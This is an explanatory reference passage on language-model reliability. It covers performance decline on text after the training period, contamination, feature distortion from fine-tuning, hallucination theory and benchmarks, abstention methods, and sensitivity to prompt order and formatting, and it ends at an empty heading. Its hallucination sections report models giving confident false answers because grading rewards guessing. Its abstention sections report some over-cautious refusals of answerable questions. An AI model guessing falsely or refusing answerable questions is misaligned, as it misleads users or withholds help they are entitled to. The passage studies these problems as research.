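People use language models on text written after the training data, but a random test set covers the same dates as the training set, so it doesn't measure how well a model handles later text. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers should treat text as a time series, training on the earlier part and testing on what follows. Their models did worse the further the test text was from the training period. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini also do worse on later data.

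Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect by pretraining a separate small model on web text from each year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they calculated the excess loss

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. If a 2015 model has a loss of 3.3 on 2020 text and a 2020 model has 3.2, the excess is 0.1. The excess grew steadily with the distance between the years, and it was larger for old models on new text than for new models on old text. Part of the change is in how people collect web text. In 2017, for instance, the main public archive began to cover many more sites. Since the end of 2022 the text also shows growing signs of AI writing.

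A larger loss does not always mean worse answers. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, on questions sorted by date. Both versions were worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers but better at answering questions about newer news articles. The news questions stopped in 2020, so the models' training cut-off, the date of their latest training text, is unlikely to explain the improvement. In tests of 19 open models on 12 datasets, predicting the next year's score from the previous year's gave an error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all past scores.

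*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster on events after their release. It also describes a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models often gave the outdated answer, probably because most of their training text predated the change.

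Many chatbots can now search the web for facts from after the cut-off, but searching does not change what the model learned in training. The model may not search if its confidence in an outdated answer is high, and a search can also return old pages.

### When the training data are unknown

"Out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning for a model fine-tuned only on SQuAD, but a much less clear one for a chatbot whose developers have not disclosed its training data. Those data may include Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They may also include the test questions themselves, a problem called contamination.

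Contamination can look like distribution shift. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's problems without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to 300 of the 1,000 older ones. It will score 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72% on the older problems and 60% on equally difficult new ones, a 12-point drop caused entirely by memorisation.

Researchers have often treated a fall in scores after a model's cut-off as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) shows that this sign is unreliable. It tested eight leading models on scientific papers published over 26 months. Scores fell after the cut-off on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' sentences, but not on questions that a language model had written about the same papers. In a collection of programming problems known for such a fall, the fall disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.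 Exact wording may help a model recall memorised text, so steady scores do not prove that a model has never seen the material.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that there is also no agreed model of what natural language as a whole looks like. It instead studies shifts in users' prompts, which researchers can measure without labelled answers.

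### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

More training, the obvious fix for a shift, can damage what pretraining provided. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole model with training only its last layer, the "head". Across ten image datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than head-only training on familiar data (85% versus 83%) but lower accuracy on new data (59% versus 66%).

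A small example shows the cause. Let x₁ count words of praise for films, such as "gripping", and x₂ words of praise for appliances, such as "sturdy". The correct score for a review is x₁ + x₂. The model computes

score = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The pretrained model already has the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new head v starts at a random value, say −2. The training data are all film reviews, so x₂ is always 0.

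- Training only the head moves v from −2 to 1. Both kinds of praise now count as +1, which is correct.
- Fine-tuning everything in small steps changes v and b₁ together until v × b₁ = 1. This happens at v ≈ −1.82 and b₁ ≈ −0.55. Nothing changes b₂, because x₂ is 0 in every example. "Gripping" now counts as +1, but "sturdy" counts as −1.82.

The fine-tuned model classifies film reviews perfectly but labels praise for a toaster as criticism. Stopping training early would not help, because b₁ goes wrong while the head is still changing.

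Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, v would already be 1 after the first step, so fine-tuning would change nothing. On the image datasets, this method did 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10 points better on new data. The problem arises when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When the new images were very similar to the old ones, full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone.

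The evidence for text is less direct. Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT models fell as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024, which fits the theory. But methods that change only a small share of a model's parameters were no more robust than full fine-tuning, so leaving most of the weights unchanged is not enough to preserve robustness.

### Updating a model without losing old knowledge

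Developers can keep a model current by continuing its pretraining on recent text. The main side effect is catastrophic forgetting. As with ELECTRA-Small, mixing in some of the old data (replay) reduces the forgetting but leaves less training time for new data.

The best balance of older and recent text depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues compared pretraining on all available web text with using only the last five years. Models trained on the recent text usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify software vulnerabilities, using the same number of labelled examples from either the latest year or all earlier years. Training on the latest year gave 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year's cases. They suggest using less of the older text without discarding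 it.

If only one fact has changed, developers can edit the weights that produce the answer, which takes far less computation than retraining. But the edit often leaves related answers unchanged. Suppose a company moves its head office from Lyon to Oslo, and developers edit the model to answer "Oslo" when asked where the office is. The model may still answer "France" when asked which country the office is in, and "the euro" when asked which currency its staff use. Repeating the edited question would not reveal these errors. Developers also have to ask questions whose answers follow from the new fact, and unrelated questions whose answers should not have changed.

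## From 2020: fluent text that is false

Most of the models in earlier sections chose a label or copied an answer from a passage. A model that writes its own sentences can also produce made-up claims that read as smoothly as true ones. These hallucinations may contradict the document the model was given, facts about the world, or both.

### Summaries that add to the article

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied systems that reduce a BBC article to one sentence. The systems learned from about 200,000 articles, each paired with the introductory sentence its journalist wrote. Trained annotators compared 500 articles with their summaries and marked any words in the summaries that the articles did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if its three annotators all marked the same word.

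"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) distinguishes two kinds of error in summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the article. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith would run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan, and a system called Khan the "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in the article, as when another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

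| Summaries written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| A convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| A transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| A transformer that started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| The journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists added unsupported details as often as the systems did, but they knew the story, so their details were presumably true. The systems learned to add such details without the knowledge needed to get them right, and over 90% of their extrinsic hallucinations were false. Pretraining helped a little, as 7.8% of the BERT system's summaries were unsupported but true, the highest share of any system.

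A summary can therefore contain a true detail that the article doesn't support, or be false because it faithfully repeats the article's mistake. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions, but someone summarising a contract or a patient's notes might not be.

The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts words shared with a reference summary. Its correlation with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was below 0.2, compared with 0.43 for a classifier that estimated whether the article entails the summary. Using the classifier to pick the best of the four systems' summaries raised the share of faithful ones from 26.9% to 31.5%. But the classifier was a BERT model trained on MNLI, and such models tend to predict entailment when the words overlap, so it might accept a false summary that rearranges the article's words.

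Correcting one kind of hallucination can also produce the other. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) presented a method that replaced names and other specifics that did not appear in the source article with ones that did. When the article contained no correct replacement, the method could swap an invented name for one that appeared in the article but was wrong in the summary. A reader checking names against the article would be less likely to notice this error.

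### Why a base model makes errors

False training text is one obvious cause of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that a base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, can be expected to produce falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a text is valid. It uses these terms:

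- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that a text the model generates is false.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid, and the other half are picked evenly from E. The model "accepts" a text as valid if its probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|.
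- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that it would accept and the share of text from the training source that it would accept.

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

and the proof takes five steps:

1. Consider the false texts that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
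2. Now consider the valid texts that the model rejects. Let r be their share of text from the training source. Since that source supplies half of the test, they add r/2 to err_iiv.
3. By the definition of δ, texts that the model would reject make up at least r − δ of its own output.
4. Little of that output can be valid. There are at most |V| valid texts in it, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, is false.
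5. Adding the false output from steps 1 and 4 gives at least twice the total test error, minus |V|/|E| and δ.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all the texts it accepts up or down together, and training would normally have made that improvement already.

### Birthdays

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular person's birthday can only guess the date. Each question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". For questions, the theorem counts the valid answers (V) and wrong answers (E) to each one, so |V|/|E| becomes 2/364, or about 0.5%.

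Suppose 20% of the questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared in training, the model knows all the others, and the training text never says "I don't know". For an unknown birthday, the calibrated choice is to give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It gets half of the test items about these people wrong, which makes err_iiv 20% × ½ = 10%. With δ = 0, the floor is

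err ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.5% − 0 = 19.5%

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

Nobody can count the facts that a training set lacks, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates how common they are from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large collection concern people it mentions only once, roughly 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people it does not mention at all. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but they help estimate how many it never saw.

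This leads to a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability for N training statements:

err ≥ (share seen once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of facts appear once in the training text and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18.0% for 100 million statements and 7.7% for one million. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore accurate only for very large collections. Training text mentions country capitals many times, so the formula gives no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

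Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model processes the word in pieces such as "EEP", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Invented references, which became less common in later models, are also hard to explain by rarity, because most publications appear in many places. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

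### What the bound does not show

The floor applies to calibrated models, and a model can escape it by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" about every unseen person, its error rate is zero. It then accepts all of its own output but only 80% of text from the training source, so δ is 20% and the floor falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

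*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every model. One of its proofs lists all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the "truth" so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. The logic is sound, but it has little bearing on real questions, because nobody chose their answers to contradict a particular model. The proof also counts any output that differs from the "truth" as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

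Another of their proofs is meant to show that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but it again guarantees only one failure per model, because it assigns input k to model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k. Listing every model infinitely many times would fix the proof.

Their argument from the halting problem is more relevant. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. But a chatbot can avoid false answers if it is allowed to leave questions unanswered, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

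### Grading that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers test models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its scoring guide suggests that an unhelpful reply could get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

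The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, then answering with a confidence of c is worth on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with 80% confidence is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, one with 75% is worth nothing, and one with 60% loses 0.6 points. They also want the question itself to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it.

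In May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

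o4-mini ranks first on ordinary accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. When the question stated that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy was then higher than o4-mini's.

Models may still respond poorly when told the penalty. In a further experiment with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four leading models tested scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers also acknowledge that real users rarely name a confidence threshold, so a test without one is more realistic in that respect.

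Some benchmarks now penalize errors. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a factual test built around a similar penalty, and the authors' company, Artificial Analysis, included the test in version 4.0 of its general ranking of models. The company's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule removes the reward for some fabrications, but a model that would otherwise fail the task still loses nothing by making something up.

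### Current rates, and why they differ

When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* announcement (2025). Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro soon led with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. Models probably improved more than the scores suggest, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

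The company's separate "hallucination rate" gives a very different ranking. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right, including refusals. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 12/21, or 57%.

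A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines most of the others. Suppose it gets 5 questions in 100 right and 8 wrong, and declines the other 87. Its hallucination rate is 8 out of the 95 questions it didn't get right, or about 8%, yet 8 of the 13 answers it gives are false.

Hallucination rates depend on the task as much as on the formula. *HalluHard* (2026) uses 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in just over 30% with it. These conversations require long, specific answers with many claims that could be wrong, whereas a SimpleQA question requires only one fact.

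*HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with artificial worlds whose true state is known. On its hard subset, seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had average failure rates between 15% and 20%. The subset consists of the 12 hardest combinations of task and format, each chosen because at least five models had failed on it at least 20% of the time, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Within the subset, the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning ranged from 0% on one combination to 50% on another. Neither HalluHard's nor HalluWorld's figures cover the leading models of December 2026, which may do better.

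### Retrieval

The most common fix is retrieval, which gives the model documents from a search before it answers. HalluHard found that web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, to 30%, so having sources available is not enough to prevent hallucinations.

A model may search for the wrong thing because it misunderstands the request. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that takes "MCP" to mean "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means the Model Context Protocol. The search may also return pages that are wrong, outdated or irrelevant. Retrieving more pages does not always help, since Mohsin and colleagues point out that irrelevant passages leave less room for the useful one in the model's limited input.

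Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested what models do with poor sources. GPT-4o-mini received ten questions, each with a passage that was on the right topic but lacked the answer, and it answered three of them. Ten other questions each came with two passages that contradicted each other, and it answered all ten instead of abstaining. The samples are very small and the model dates from 2024, but the second result illustrates a problem specific to retrieval. An answer taken from one of two conflicting sources looks well supported to a reader who checks only the cited source.

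Search also does nothing for errors such as miscounted letters. And when it finds no answer, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

### Abstention

Hintsanen's experiment also compared two ways of making models abstain. The first, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 50 test questions, 40 of which had no supported answer. But each model also declined one of the ten answerable questions, which the paper reports as 10% over-cautious abstention. With only ten such questions, the true rate could be far lower or several times higher.

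The second was a gate, a separate program that blocks poorly supported answers. It computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three attempts at the question, P the similarity of the answers when the question is reworded, and C the share of the answer's words that appear in the source. The gate blocks an answer if S is above 0.55. It let through every answerable question, but it missed 70% of the cases with conflicting sources. In those cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26, so S was at most 0.54. The model had picked one source and stuck to it, and the gate measures consistency, not truth.

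Hintsanen then asked 100 general-knowledge questions without supplying any source, and counted every answer as a hallucination. The gate blocked 98% to 100% of the answers, which looks like a success only because of this scoring rule. The questions have known answers, and a system that refused nearly all of them would be of little use to someone who has no documents to supply.

Results on SimpleQA give a better idea of the side effects. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they were inconsistent. The error rates in the table are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty.

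| Model | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. The researchers report that this conflict disappears when the question states the scoring rule, because the check then improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, they used a different procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so that result does not show that a model can abstain without lowering its score.

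Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes similar trade-offs elsewhere, such as gains in safety that reduce accuracy, and notes that there is no framework for weighing them. (Refusals that come from safety training are a separate problem, covered in a later section.)

A model can get better at abstaining without abstaining more often. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

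They traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Those in earlier layers made answering more likely, and those in later layers did not counteract this enough. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models, and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It needed labelled examples, although it also worked on benchmarks it had not been trained on. Many of the test questions were unanswerable for anyone, for instance because a document was missing. Recognising those may be easier than recognising an answerable question for which the model lacks the answer.

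### Preference training and calibration

A developer could also have a model abstain whenever its own probability for an answer is low. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and training on rewards can undo that. Suppose answer A is right in 70% of the cases that look alike to the model. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Now reward the model with one point for each right answer. If it chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

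0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model learns to choose A every time, and its probabilities no longer reveal that it is wrong in 30% of these cases. Training on human preferences can have the same effect, if people rate the likeliest answer highest.

OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the same stage of training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

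Poor calibration remained common in 2025, when most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, not how often it hallucinates. A model that answers every question wrong but attaches 0% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated.

### Errors in use

Lawyers were among the first professionals to get into public trouble over hallucinations. In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had cited decisions invented by ChatGPT in a filing, and kept standing by them after the court questioned whether the decisions existed.

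The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to a summary by the data site Voronoi. Misrepresentation covers more than invented facts, so this figure is not comparable with the rates on factual tests.

There is less evidence on hallucination in medicine than the amount of writing about it suggests. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* included 21 sources, of which only five were empirical studies or model evaluations. They differed so much in their models, settings and definitions of hallucination that the reviewers did not try to calculate an overall rate.

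## From 2021: answers that change with the wording of the prompt

A model that answers a question correctly may get the same question wrong when it is worded differently. This became a practical problem with GPT-3, because users could define a task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. A typical prompt contained a few labeled texts, followed by a new text for the model to label. The user had to choose the examples, their order and the layout, and each choice could change accuracy substantially.

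### The order of the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and had it label others. Reordering the four could move its accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with just two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. The researchers identified three causes:

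- The model overused labels that were common in the prompt. When it completed facts after seeing four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have.
- It favoured labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured label words that were common in its pretraining text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

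Adding an example to the prompt could therefore lower accuracy. On the task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put four example film reviews in the prompt and tried all 24 orders on models of different sizes. Some orders scored over 85% and others around 50%. Good orders did not carry over between models. One scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next largest. With the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation across orders was only 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on another classification task.

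Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every text the same label. So to find better orders without labelled data, Lu and colleagues had the model write some texts and label them under each order, then chose the orders that produced the most even mix of labels. On film reviews, this raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%. Later methods reorder the examples for each new question or search for an order with reinforcement learning, but *Order Matters* (2025) stresses how hard it is to find an order that works everywhere.

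### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues corrected the model's output instead. They called their method contextual calibration, by analogy with setting a scale to zero before weighing. (Elsewhere in this reference, calibration means agreement between confidence and accuracy.) It has three steps:

1. Keep the prompt's examples, but replace the new text with one that has no content, such as "N/A".
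2. Record the probability the model gives to each label. Any difference between the labels must come from the prompt or from pretraining.
3. For a real text, divide each label's probability by the probability recorded for that label, and choose the label with the highest result:

   score(label) = p(label | text) / p(label | "N/A")

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 58% and 42%. The uncorrected answer is "positive". The correction changes the scores to 0.58/0.618 ≈ 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 ≈ 1.10 for negative, so the answer becomes "negative". The correction raises the threshold for calling a review positive from 50% to 61.8%.

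With four examples, the correction raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. GPT-3's largest gain was about 38 points, from 22.0% to 59.7%, by the biggest version on the 14-topic task with no examples. Losses were rare and mostly small. The worst was in extracting departure dates, where accuracy fell from 97.9% to 95.5%.

The result depends somewhat on which empty text is used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty text and 79.4% with "the man." Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy but did not solve the ordering problem, as accuracy still varied widely between orders. Calibration also treats all labels as equally likely beforehand. If nine in ten incoming messages are complaints, a lean towards "complaint" is useful, and removing it could cause new errors.

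### Formatting

Formatting changes that most readers would ignore can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and examples fixed and varied only the layout, such as the capitalization of "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing, and whether options were numbered or lettered. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten plausible formats and calculated the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

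The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In a fifth of the tasks, every LLaMA-2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points. Larger models, more examples and training on instructions did not eliminate the problem. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Because a spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, and tends to grow with the number of formats, most users would lose fewer points than this.

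Formatting can also change which model scores higher. In a comparison of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one model led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different format. A comparison that uses a single format may therefore favor the model that the format suits.

### A sentence pattern in place of the question

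Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found a shortcut that may explain some of this sensitivity. A model answered "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" and gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech. The researchers suspected that models learn to associate such sequences with subject areas, as the older classifiers in an earlier section associated single words with labels. A model might then answer "France" to a question about food in Paris if the question has the grammar of a geography question.

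A model could answer the nonsense question just by associating Paris with France, so this example proves little. For a controlled test, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely so that only the pattern indicated the topic. One statement about countries took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", where the model had to supply Y.

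They then tested the same facts in the pattern from training and in a pattern from another subject. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrased the statements with different grammar. The table shows the share of correct answers for the model with 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
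|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The pattern mattered, so the model had not simply memorised which names go together. The smaller models had similar drops, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51. Antonyms changed the meaning but hardly affected the answers, as long as the pattern stayed the same. Random words did affect them, so in this test the model did not usually answer nonsense questions like the one about Paris "clouded".

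The design probably exaggerates the drop. A vague statement about a person could call for a birthplace, an occupation or a native language, and in training the pattern was often the only way to tell which, so it made sense to rely on it. When the pattern comes from another subject, there may be no single right answer.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. For each text, they separated the prompt templates that led a model to the correct answer from those that did not, and treated the successful ones as belonging to the text's subject. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment, OLMo 2 scored 0.85 with the successful templates and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both. This is weaker evidence, because any model sensitive to wording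 would tend to do better with templates that had already worked. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could not confirm what data those models had trained on. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

### How much newer models still vary

Reasoning models vary much less on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three different prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another described an expert and a method for solving the question, and the third asked for only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect either. Two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, scored between 57% and 63%,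 and their results were too noisy to rule out differences of two points. A score near 98% leaves little room for variation, so the large models might be less stable on harder questions.

A model can also have a high average and still fail now and then on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this in November 2026 with 544 simple questions, 58% of which include an image. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the details of the picture but require the same skill. The 18 models answered every question six times, which gave two measures:

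- Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are right.
- Consistent accuracy is the probability that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, are all right.

Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times. It gets three of them right every time and the fourth right five times. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. For the fourth question, there are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries, and 5 of them leave out the wrong answer. The consistent accuracy for the family is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

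Over many families, the gap between the measures depends on how the errors are distributed. All three models in this example have a single-try accuracy of 96% on 100 families:

| How the model fails | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always wrong on all four questions in 4 families | 96% |
| Always wrong on one question in each of 16 families | 84% |
| Wrong at random on 4% of tries at every question | 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52% |

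The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on consistent accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind it on single tries (91.2%) but 29 points behind on consistency (63.0%). On average, of the questions a model didn't get right all six times, it got about half wrong every time and half wrong only sometimes.

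For the 12 best models, most question families with any error had only one question that models got wrong, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. So small changes to a question can still matter, although some variants change the right answer or the picture as well as the words. Models misread the image in 73% of wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models had a consistent accuracy of 83% to 97%. In 8% of wrong answers, a model missed a changed detail in the question and gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise.

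These rates don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody measured how consistent they were across repeats and variants.

More reasoning before the answer reduces some of these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistent accuracy from 55% to 98% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

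### Using several wordings

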